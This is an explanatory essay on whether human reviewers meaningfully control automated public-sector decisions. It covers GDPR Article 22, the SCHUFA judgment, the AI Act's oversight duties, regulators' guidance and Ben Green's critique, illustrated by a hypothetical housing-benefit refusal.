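# Human intervention in automated administrative decisions: what people can control, what better tools could add, and what a ban would change

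## Automated decisions by public bodies and what the law asks of the human

An administrative decision is a public body's ruling on one person's rights or duties, such as granting or refusing a benefit, issuing a visa or setting a tax bill. Public bodies have long used computers to prepare such rulings, and in some areas software now issues them. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring that a human be able to step in. Two EU laws contain well-known rules of this kind. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions in which no person has played a real part. The AI Act of 2024 requires the makers and users of certain systems to ensure that people can oversee them.

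People disagree about whether the human reviewer controls the outcome. Some think human review works if the organisation supports it well enough, while critics think it mostly makes bad systems look respectable. Some would ban fully automated decisions, and others would allow them as long as anyone who asks can have a person review the decision. All of these positions depend on claims about what a reviewer can do at a particular point in a particular case, so it helps to consider a specific one.

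### One claim from application to notice

Suppose a shop worker named Ana applies for housing benefit. Anyone who earns less than €1,200 a month is entitled to it. Ana earns €900 because her employer cut her hours in the spring, but the tax register still shows the €1,400 she earned before.

Software processes the claim before anyone assesses it. One program fills in the online form from public registers and enters €1,400 in the income box. Another picks the office that will handle the claim. Ana or a clerk can correct the figure if they notice it. The law tends to treat such preparatory steps lightly, even though a wrong income can enter the file at this stage. Under the European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of guidance on the AI Act, a system counts as high-risk if it helps to determine whether an authority grants, denies, reduces, revokes or reclaims a benefit. The guidance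 excludes a tool that matches people with suitable services and pre-fills the applications, and one that only names the official who should assess a claim.

A matching program then compares the form with the tax register. It finds no discrepancy, since the form took its figure from there.

Next, a risk model may score the claim for likely fraud or error, and the score determines how closely an official examines it. The British Home Office used such a tool for visas between 2015 and 2020. *When Is a Decision Automated?* (Palmiotto, 2024) recounts that the tool sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality, and that officials scrutinised the groups rated riskier more closely. When two campaigning organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". It promised to stop using the tool in August 2020,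 before a court could hear the case. An official can disregard such a score and open the file anyway, if the office's procedure and workload allow it.

The eligibility program then applies the income limit and produces a refusal, because €1,400 is above €1,200. Depending on how the office has set it up, the program either sends the refusal or shows it to an official as a proposal. The official will find nothing wrong if they only compare the screen with the register, but if they ask Ana for a recent payslip, they can replace the refusal with a grant, which is an override.

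Software can also write the notice, including the reasons. A person who reads the notice before it goes out has a last chance to ask where the figure came from. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, describe a worry that officials will defer to the system until the reasons they give do little more than refer to its output. They note that French law requires authorities to tell people how much an algorithm contributed to a decision, what data it processed and what parameters it used, even where it only assisted the official.

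Once the notice arrives, Ana can object. If the program issued the refusal by itself, this is the first time a person reads her claim. But objecting may be hard for her. *Recital 58* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), part of the preamble to the EU's AI Act, describes people who apply for or receive benefits as typically dependent on them and vulnerable in relation to the authority. If Ana wins her benefit, software may compare her records again months later and propose to cut it or claim it back, and a person can then intervene at the same points as before.

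### What kind of decision, and what kind of software

The income test in Ana's case is a bound decision, which means the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known. If she earns €900, the office must pay. A reviewer's only control is to get the facts right and notice when the program has the rule wrong. If the law also let the office pay people above the limit "in cases of hardship", deciding whether to pay them would be a discretionary decision, because the official would have to use judgement. A reviewer could then disagree with the software even when both had the same correct facts, and no calculation could settle the disagreement.

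Software also differs in how its mistakes can be found. An eligibility program usually follows fixed rules that people wrote down. If the legal limit is €1,200 and a programmer enters €1,100, the program wrongly refuses everyone who earns between those amounts, and an official who knows the law can find the mistake by working through one such case by hand. A learned model has no such rule to check. Developers fit it to past cases, and it returns a probability, say a 70% chance that a claim contains an error. An official who checks Ana's file may find that her claim is in order, but that does not show that the 70% is wrong, because three in ten such claims should be in order. Testing whether the model's probabilities are accurate requires results from many cases.

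Authorities differ in how much of a decision they leave to software, regardless of how the software works. In decision support, a system produces a score or recommendation and an official formally decides. In a fully automated decision, no person is meaningfully involved before the result takes effect. Many authorities combine the two, depending on the outcome. Palmiotto reports that Norway's immigration directorate automated some family immigration and citizenship cases, but only those that end in approval; a caseworker handles the rest. Similarly, under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues the authorisation if its checks find nothing. If there is a hit, staff at a national office decide.

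People can also intervene at different times. Before any claim arrives, officials can test the program and choose the score that triggers an investigation, and their choices then apply to every case. During a decision, an official can examine a claim after the program produces its result but before the notice is sent. After the decision, a person may review the case because the claimant asked (review on request) or because an auditor selected the file in a sample. Early checks can prevent thousands of errors of one type but will miss one household's unusual circumstances. Late checks can catch those circumstances, but the household may already be behind on rent.

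### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The wording did not make clear whether a person had to invoke this right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled this in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA after the company in the case. The Court held that the article prohibits such decisions in principle, and that an organisation can infringe it even if no individual complains. "In principle" means that the prohibition has listed exceptions.

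Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office has no contract with Ana, and it could hardly call her consent free when she needs the money for rent. The exception that matters for public bodies is therefore authorisation by law. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, must meet stricter conditions. They require safeguards and either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

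For decisions based on a contract or consent, the article gives the person at least the rights to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. For decisions that a statute authorises, it requires only "suitable measures". Lazcoz and de Hert (2022), in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems*, criticised the article for not specifying what those measures should be. A year later the CJEU, drawing on the GDPR's preamble, held that they must include at least the same three rights, as well as technical and organisational steps to minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

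Ana's benefits office thus has two lawful routes. An official can take a real part in the decision before the notice goes out or, if a statute allows it, the program can decide and the office can give her access to a person afterwards. Lazcoz and de Hert call the first a human in the loop and the second a human on request. They add that claimants cannot easily check the first route, because they have no individual right to know who was in the loop or what that person did.

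It is less clear whether the article covers every simple calculation. According to the commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, technical complexity is irrelevant, so even a plain if-then program can take a prohibited decision. But the decision must involve some minimum evaluation of the person, so a bare comparison of fingerprints would not be covered. Lazcoz and de Hert read the prohibition as applying whether or not the processing involves profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Whether the article covers an income test like Ana's may depend on which reading is right. It is also unclear whether the article covers favourable decisions. Palmiotto argues that it does, because the parallel EU directive on law enforcement mentions "adverse" effects and the GDPR does not.

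A decision can count as "solely" automated even if a clerk clicks "confirm" on each result, according to guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities last revised in February 2018. If "solely" were read literally, an office could use that click to escape the article. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), quotes the guidelines' requirement that human oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidelines, the person overseeing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and must consider all the relevant data. The decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's output without any actual influence on the result, but not if a person treats the output as a recommendation and takes other factors into account.

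If an official signs off on a decision without real influence over it, the review is token and the office is in the same legal position as if no one had reviewed the decision. British statute now contains a similar test. Under the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". In the EU, the current wording of Article 22 still applies for now. EU governments agreed a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR in October 2026, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its own only in February 2027.

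### When a score is already the decision

The SCHUFA case tested a different way around the article. SCHUFA is a private German company that gives its clients, including banks, estimates of how likely a person is to repay. After it passed on negative information about a woman the Court calls OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and broadly outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court in Luxembourg.

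The CJEU found that SCHUFA's scoring met each of the article's conditions. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. The scoring was profiling, and so automated. It also significantly affected applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Because the score played a "determining role" in granting credit, the Court held that producing it was itself an automated decision.

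The Court's reasoning was partly practical. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain to OQ the logic behind her score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not have that information. The ruling did not outlaw scoring. It left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law contained a valid exception, according to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

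Article 22 applies to public authorities as well as private companies, so the judgment matters well beyond credit. If one agency's model scores benefit claims and another agency refuses nearly everyone with a bad score, the scoring itself may be the prohibited decision, even if an official signs each refusal. Palmiotto welcomes the ruling but argues that the bank in this case clearly exercised no discretion, and that "determining role" will be harder to apply where officials sometimes depart from the score. The Court did not say what percentage of decisions must follow the score, so a court that faces a closer case will need evidence of how often officials depart from it, and on what grounds.

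The gap that worried the CJEU also arose from having three parties. An agency that both scores and decides holds the information itself, so it cannot say that someone else has it. For such an agency, the main test is the older one of whether its officials have any actual influence on the result.

### The AI Act's duty of human oversight

Article 22 concerns how an organisation reached one decision about one person. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, from the design stage, and covers high-risk systems whether they make decisions or only advise. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, meaning the company or body that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

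The article then lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Finally, they must be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation and to stop the system safely. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, but not for benefit systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

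These requirements concern what an overseer is able to do, but whether the overseer does it depends on the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes decisions about them or assists in making them. Kastanas and Pavlidis read the two articles together as requiring more than formal or symbolic oversight. The paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* is more critical of how the duties are divided, because providers must enable awareness of automation bias, while its causes include both design and the context in which people work.

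A fixed-rule benefit program may or may not count as an AI system under the Act. Recital 12 excludes software that only executes operations under rules defined solely by people, but an annex that lawmakers added in 2026 lists expert and knowledge-based systems as a type of AI, alongside machine learning. A complex rule engine might or might not count, and a plain calculator like the one used in Ana's case probably doesn't. The GDPR can apply either way.

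None of these oversight duties binds a benefits office yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) entered into force. It amended the Act to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027 for benefit systems and the other uses listed in Annex III. Lawmakers said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the supervising authorities in time. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms the new date.

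Systems already in service have longer to comply. If a high-risk system is in use before 2 December 2027, the duties apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office that launched a scoring model in 2025 and leaves the design alone could therefore run it until August 2030 before Article 14 applied. Until then, the person affected has to rely on Article 22, national administrative law and the courts.

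### What a person needs to control an outcome

The legal texts name several things that a reviewer must have, and Ana's refusal shows what each is for.

First, the official needs information from outside the system. An official who sees only the word "refused" and a figure of €1,400 can check the subtraction and nothing else. To catch the error, the official needs the payslip, or at least the date of the register entry. If the system uses a learned model, the official also needs to know what went into the score, information the banks in SCHUFA lacked.

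A competent overseer knows both the benefit rules and how this system tends to fail. For example, someone who knows that the register lags by several months will ask about recent changes in working hours. The 2026 amendments loosened the AI Act's general rule on staff training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee any particular level. The amendments kept the specific requirement that overseers be competent.

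The official needs enough time to review each case, and needs it before the refusal takes effect. In the AEPD's example of too little time, a reviewer who must check a hundred 100-page reports in a day has to read about 21 pages a minute.

Authority means that the office's rules allow the official to change the result and its software makes this possible. A right to override in the manual is of little use if the only option on the screen is "confirm", or if the case locks once the program has calculated the amount.

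The last condition is that the official has a reason to use that authority. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 deals with officials' incentives, although the AEPD tells organisations to look for pressures that discourage staff from disputing a result. A reason might come from professional duty, from a supervisor who checks confirmations as closely as overrides, or from having to answer to the claimant in person. Without such a reason, an official may have the payslip, the training, a free half-hour and a working override button, and still confirm Ana's refusal because only an override requires a written justification.

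## The view that human review works when it is properly organised

Europe's data protection regulators believe that people can control automated decisions with the software agencies already use, if agencies organise the work properly rather than simply adding a person. They think human review usually fails for reasons an agency can find and remove, such as an impossible workload or a penalty for overriding the system.

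Three regulators have set out this view in detail. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on a draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), in March and published the final guidance in July. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) in September. In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) examined recruitment software in *Meaningful human involvement* and published draft guidance for all kinds of organisations, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

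Their case rests on officials being able to recognise or find out things that the software cannot. In the AP's example, an algorithm may flag a claim as fraudulent because of a misplaced comma in an amount, while a person quickly recognises the typing error. An algorithm may also produce a wrong result from an empty address field when the person's address is protected for their safety, whereas an official can telephone and ask. The AP concedes that officials have biases too and that an algorithm sometimes weighs a factor better than they do, so it does not want reviewers to have unlimited freedom.

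### The criteria and the failures behind them

**Who reviews.** The AP asks whether the reviewer could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know roughly how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. Reviewers who couldn't make the decision themselves will tend to defer to the algorithm. Without knowing how it works and how often it errs, a reviewer would have to redo the whole assessment to judge a single result. Few people in specialised fields have both kinds of knowledge, so the AP suggests pairing caseworkers with colleagues who understand the algorithm.

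The EDPS adds that training should include real examples of the system getting things wrong, because research has found that this can reduce automation bias. It also requires "fitting intentions", a condition it takes from Sterz and colleagues' *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). A reviewer has fitting intentions if they are trying to protect the people affected. An official who understands the system and could overrule it may still not meet this condition if they work to a target that rewards volume.

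According to the AP, the data that reviewers must consider can include facts the algorithm never had. This criterion is meant to stop officials from only checking the algorithm's result against its own inputs. The order of the information also matters, because an official who first reads "potential fraudster" will see the rest of the file in that light. One remedy is to have officials decide some cases before they see the algorithm's result, and then compare the two.

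The AP sets no minimum time for a review, because a decision with small consequences may need less time than one that could make someone lose their home. It looks at daily quotas and at how long reviewers usually take. Too little time leads reviewers to confirm decisions routinely. The AP also thinks human intervention tends to be less meaningful when a person only checks a finished result, because the decision has essentially been made by then. It accepts that a thorough analysis at that stage can still be meaningful.

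A reviewer needs permission to overrule the system and has to know how. In one of the AP's examples, a manager sees at once that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has explained how to correct it. Fear can also keep reviewers from overruling the system. The AP cites Poland's employment service, where staff rarely went against the system's results and a handbook warned them that it recorded every change. The AP concludes that agencies should not punish reviewers for mistakes but must still assess the quality of their reviews.

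**How the agency checks.** The simplest measure is how often reviewers override the system, but the AP treats this only as a starting point. If officials change 2% of results, the system may be very accurate or the officials may not be reading the files. To tell these apart, the AP suggests "mystery shopping", in which the agency inserts misleading data or wrong results and sees whether reviewers notice. This measures the catch rate, the share of the system's wrong results that reviewers correct. The EDPS describes a similar practice in airport security, where software adds fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they missed one. Such tests also help to keep people alert when real errors are rare.

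Agencies can also mix in people whom the algorithm did not select, so that reviewers cannot assume it flagged everyone on the list. They can also have two officials judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. The EDPS is more cautious about reviewing only a sample of decisions afterwards. This costs less, but the harm may already have happened, and an error in a file outside the sample may never be found.

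### Sixty files a day

Suppose a caseworker called Jonas works in the benefits office that handles Ana's claim. He reviews 60 proposed decisions in a seven-hour day. He has taken the training course, can see where each figure came from, and can amend any result. His manager reports that he spends an average of seven minutes on each file and overrides 5% of the proposals. By these measures, his review looks sound.

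But the program divides his files into two groups. It marks 40 for closer examination, and he gives each of those ten minutes. The other 20 are refusals in which the income is above the limit. He gives each of those one minute, long enough to see that €1,400 is more than €1,200 and that the tax register shows the same income. All three of his daily overrides come from the first group. Ana's claim is in the second, and he confirms the refusal.

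The ICO describes a similar case in recruitment. Software rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager is trained to review every score but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that these rejections are solely automated, even though other applicants to the same employer had a real review. By that reasoning, Jonas is meaningfully involved in 40 decisions a day, and the other 20 are solely automated. The office probably does not know that it would need a legal basis for those 20.

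The EDPS goes further and thinks that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself and arrange its oversight accordingly.

Jonas does not have time to fix this. If a proper check of a refusal takes 15 minutes, because he has to request a payslip and read it, the 20 refusals need 300 minutes. With the other 40 files, he would have 700 minutes of work in a 420-minute day, so the office would need two-thirds more caseworker time. It could save some of that time by asking claimants for a recent payslip before their files reach him.

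### The duty to inquire before signing

A second argument for the view comes from administrative law and covers decisions that a person actually makes. In Britain, people subject to a significant, solely automated decision have a right to human intervention and a right to contest the result. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, points out that these safeguards do not apply once human involvement is meaningful, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. Huq argues that public authorities still have an older duty to make reasonable inquiries before they decide.

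The duty takes its name from a dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester, reported in 1977. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools. A newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils in the little time left before the school year. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary thought the council was acting unreasonably and ordered it to carry out the original plan.

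Lord Diplock, one of the judges, examined whether the minister had asked himself the right question when making that order, and whether he had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The right question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers, so Lord Diplock considered that the minister had not informed himself adequately.

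Jonas's minute with Ana's file has a similar weakness. He checked what the register contains, but the legal question is what Ana earns. If the office knows that the register lags by several months, she could argue that a reasonable authority would have asked for a payslip.

Huq would extend the inquiry beyond the facts of the case. An authority that relies substantially on an AI recommendation should also find out whether the system is reliable and suitable for the task. In practice the agency has to do most of this, since Jonas cannot test a model himself. The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*, warning that a council may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where important inputs came from or how good they are.

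The duty is limited. Huq explains that, under a 2014 judgment, the authority mainly decides how much to inquire. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient, not merely because another check would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig has questioned whether this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because the more an authority relies on a system, the more a rational decision depends on information about the system's reliability. The courts also expect more of an authority where the law gives it wide discretion.

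A further rule requires an official who has discretion to actually exercise it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing*, an English case from 1970, the housing minister refused permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. The House of Lords confirmed the same year, in *British Oxygen*, that a public body may still follow a general policy as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with something new to say.

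Suppose Jonas's office is also allowed to pay people above the limit in cases of hardship, and a model scores each applicant's hardship. Jonas can use the score as a guide. But if he is told to refuse everyone who scores below 60, whatever the applicant tells him, whoever set the threshold has made the decision, and his signature does not make the refusal lawful. The rule makes little difference to Ana's income test, because the law leaves no room for choice there.

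### Objections in the Dutch consultation

Government agencies, companies, foundations and academics responded to the AP's draft. The AP summarised their comments without names in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), so readers cannot tell which came from the agencies that would have to apply the guidance.

The most serious objection was that people cannot intervene meaningfully if nobody can explain the algorithm or its data in terms they understand. Respondents gave the example of machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. The AP had already accepted part of this in its draft. It wrote that agencies can generally organise good intervention for fixed-rule programs. It also wrote that the complexity of machine learning can be a problem, although new techniques may provide enough insight. The objection is strongest when a model predicts something. An official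 can check an income against a payslip without understanding the software, but has no equivalent document for checking a 70% risk of future error.

Some respondents thought that reviewers should never receive a finished decision from an algorithm, and that people should be involved earlier. Others worried that individual reviewers may be held responsible for errors that often result from broader choices about the system. They added that a reviewer's presence could make the system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, has developed a similar critique at length. Respondents also asked whether agencies have the power to impose requirements on outside developers, whose design choices may limit what a reviewer can do.

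Several wanted firmer law and asked what legal status the guidance would have, what exactly counts as a "decision", and when a decision affects someone significantly. The AP replied publicly when it released the final version, in its press release of 24 July, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). It described the guidance as practical help and acknowledged that the guidance did not answer the last two questions. It promised to work that year on what "significantly affected" means and on what agencies must tell people about automated decisions. The draft had already addressed blame by stating that the organisation must keep final responsibility.

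The criteria have consequences even without a clear legal status. In October 2024, the AP advised that agencies may use software to select people for checks without a specific statute, if they have dealt with the risk of discrimination and a person then meaningfully reviews the selected cases. It later cited its guidance in a letter to the Dutch tax authority, which could not always show that such a review had taken place.

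### Evidence that would count against the view

The regulators' documents are better at explaining why review failed than at showing that it succeeded. Most of their examples are of agencies that lacked one or more of the conditions. These examples do not show that review works when all the conditions are present, and the EDPS itself calls for standard measures of how well human oversight performs. Supporters could also blame every failure on poor organisation. To test the view fairly, they would have to define proper organisation in advance.

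An agency could test this view by giving trained reviewers enough time, information and authority, and then inserting wrong results among their files. If the reviewers still missed most of the wrong results, that would be strong evidence against the view.

A high catch rate would not be enough to show that human review works, because reviewers can also change correct results to wrong ones. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 claims wrong. Reviewers with a catch rate of 60% correct 30 of them. But if they also change 5% of the 950 correct results, they introduce about 48 new errors, and the office ends up with 68 wrong decisions instead of 50. Agencies therefore need to measure this second percentage, the false override rate, as well as the catch rate.

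The EDPS also quotes a more basic doubt from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. Her argument seems weaker for a benefits official who can consult a payslip the machine never had than for one who sees only the model's inputs and score. If reviewers did no better with independent information than without it, much of the regulators' case would fail.

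The view could also fail because of cost. An agency might reach a high catch rate in a pilot where each caseworker handles 20 files a day, then go back to 60 because it cannot pay for more staff. If most agencies did this, proper review would be possible in principle, but people like Ana would still not get it.

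## The view that human review mostly lends cover to flawed systems

Some critics doubt that better organisation can fix human review. They think people are poor at checking algorithms even when they have time and authority, and that requiring a reviewer does harm because it makes agencies and the public more willing to accept systems that nobody should be using. Green makes this case most fully in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022, first posted in 2021).

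### Forty-one policies and one assumption

Green collected 41 policy documents on how people should oversee governments' algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, and eight were official guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American tools: risk scores for criminal defendants, and a score that helps child welfare staff in Allegheny County choose which families to investigate.

Green grouped the documents by the principle each emphasised. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, so that a judge, for example, may depart from a risk score. Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence contradicts this.

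Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions do not cover most of the systems that cause public concern, because an official makes the final decision. They also give agencies an incentive to add a nominal reviewer, although European regulators do not accept nominal review. Twelve of these policies let people ask for human intervention afterwards, but by then the decision may have harmed them, and many won't know they can ask.

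Discretion helps only if officials know when to use it. In the experiments Green cites, people often rejected good advice from an algorithm and followed bad advice.

Like the data protection regulators, policies that call for "meaningful" involvement require reviewers to have authority, understanding and all the relevant information. Green replies that officials in most high-stakes settings can already disagree with the algorithm, and that this has not improved results. Explanations of an algorithm can lead people to trust its wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists after training. People also give extra weight to whatever factor the algorithm highlights, often without noticing.

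If reviewers cannot catch errors, requiring human review gives false reassurance. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about the score's errors and biases but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He argues that if the court did not trust COMPAS, it should have kept the score away from judges until its quality improved.

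Green applies the same reasoning to overrides generally. If officials often need to overrule an algorithm because it is inaccurate or ignores something important, he thinks the agency should fix the algorithm or stop using it.

### Who takes the blame

Green also argues that a human reviewer protects the people who chose the system. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective and precise, but described it as a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call a related practice "agency laundering", in which people obscure their own responsibility by having a technology or process act for them.

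In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and noted that the detective and the commanding officer had been disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated better but holds the chief and the companies more responsible.

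In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such operators to the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, because they absorb the blame and protect the system. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and managers had ignored repeated trouble with clogged filters. Jonas is in a similar position at the benefits office. If Ana complains, his name is on the refusal, although he chose neither the outdated register nor the quota of 60 files.

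Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses "quasi-automation" to mean an otherwise automated process in which a person only rubber-stamps the results. One of his examples is border police who search passengers picked out by an algorithm. He argues that officers in practice follow every lead and are personally liable for mistakes, while no framework makes the software's developers liable. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca), he described people looking over automated results for "three to five seconds" and said organisations do this to evade legal rules.

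His evidence on border police is thin. He relies partly on conversations with people who know the field and an estimate that EU border guards have 12 seconds to judge a traveller. That estimate does not measure how long they spend on a lead from an algorithm. Deliberate evasion is also harder to establish than hasty review, because an agency may appoint a reviewer in good faith and then give them too many files.

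Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation, most of which resemble the regulators' criteria, such as too little time or information. He adds liability as a sign, because the more of it a reviewer carries if the system fails, the more likely the organisation put them there to take the blame. He would extend the rules on full automation to quasi-automation and match people's liability to their actual control. His model is a 2014 EU aviation regulation, which calls for a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions in line with their training and experience but does not tolerate gross negligence or wilful violations.

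Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, and a person can take part in it. In everyday use, however, keeping someone "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. The phrase can therefore suggest that a person has control when they only see the results. Wilson and colleagues call this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, and suggest asking what effect the person has on the decision and what evidence shows it. The paper is an argument about language and does not measure how common the practice is.

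### A benefits tool described as decision support

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how an unnamed Dutch city presents such a system to the public. The city publishes a register of its algorithms. One of the 18 in use is Avola, which applies welfare law as coded rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant is eligible. The city rates Avola high-risk, and assures readers in the register entry that it makes no automatic decisions and that the caseworker has the final say.

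Four municipal employees, two members of the ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations mapped who controls Avola, and the researchers used the maps to work out how its safeguards might fail. One participant, a legal adviser, pointed out that the register could not show the conditions in which caseworkers decide, such as whether they are short of time or must write a justification for quality assurance staff whenever they depart from Avola's advice. In one scenario, Avola uses outdated records, much as the program did in Ana's case. The caseworker trusts it because it simply "implements the law", and wrongly refuses the claim.

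This scenario is hypothetical. The researchers did not interview caseworkers or count wrong decisions, so their study cannot establish whether the review of Avola's results is token. They did read the city's assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. Its answer to a question about which error measures the city used was that errors happen, but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". The researchers found no evidence of rights violations and thought the developer might have run tests that the assessment left out. But the city offered its caseworkers as a safeguard without recording how often Avola was wrong, and without that figure no one can calculate what share of its errors they catch.

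### Green's alternative

Green proposes a process he calls institutional oversight, in which agencies would have to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before they adopt it. He does not want to remove human reviewers or ban all algorithms.

An agency must first justify using an algorithm at all. Green would rule out some uses however accurate the software is, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the agency considers how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task in question, and outsiders can examine its code, training data and development. The tests must be stricter when errors would do more harm. Green combines the two considerations like this:

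| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited human involvement | People decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit |
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm may assist if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |

Ana's income test needs little discretion, so Green's scheme could allow a program to decide it alone, but only if the program is trustworthy. Suppose the office compared the register with recent payslips in 500 past claims and found that 40 incomes, or 8%, were out of date. It would know about the problem before launch and could ask every claimant for a payslip, so Jonas would not have to discover it one file at a time.

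If an agency wants people to work with an algorithm, it must also show that those people can do what it expects of them. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by tests with the officials who would use the system. Suppose caseworkers get 900 of 1,000 test claims right without the program, the program gets 940 right by itself, and caseworkers using the program get 920 right. The program has improved the caseworkers' decisions, but together they make 20 more mistakes than the program would alone, so the agency should not present the caseworkers' review as a safeguard. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring the system after launch, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

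Finally, the agency publishes its justification and evidence, and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. For national agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains how the final version responds to them. If the algorithm later did harm, people would first ask why the agency had adopted it. Staff could still be held accountable, but their leaders could not blame them for failing at a task that no evidence suggested they could do.

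### Whether review fails or agencies do it badly

Green's evidence gives lawmakers good reason not to assume that reviewers catch errors, but it does not show that reviewers cannot catch them. The weak average results may reflect how agencies and researchers have set up most reviews. Green calls whether review can be improved an "open empirical question" and mentions promising methods, such as having officials decide first, which the AP also suggests. He also cites a study in which staff overrode many of the Allegheny County tool's errors.

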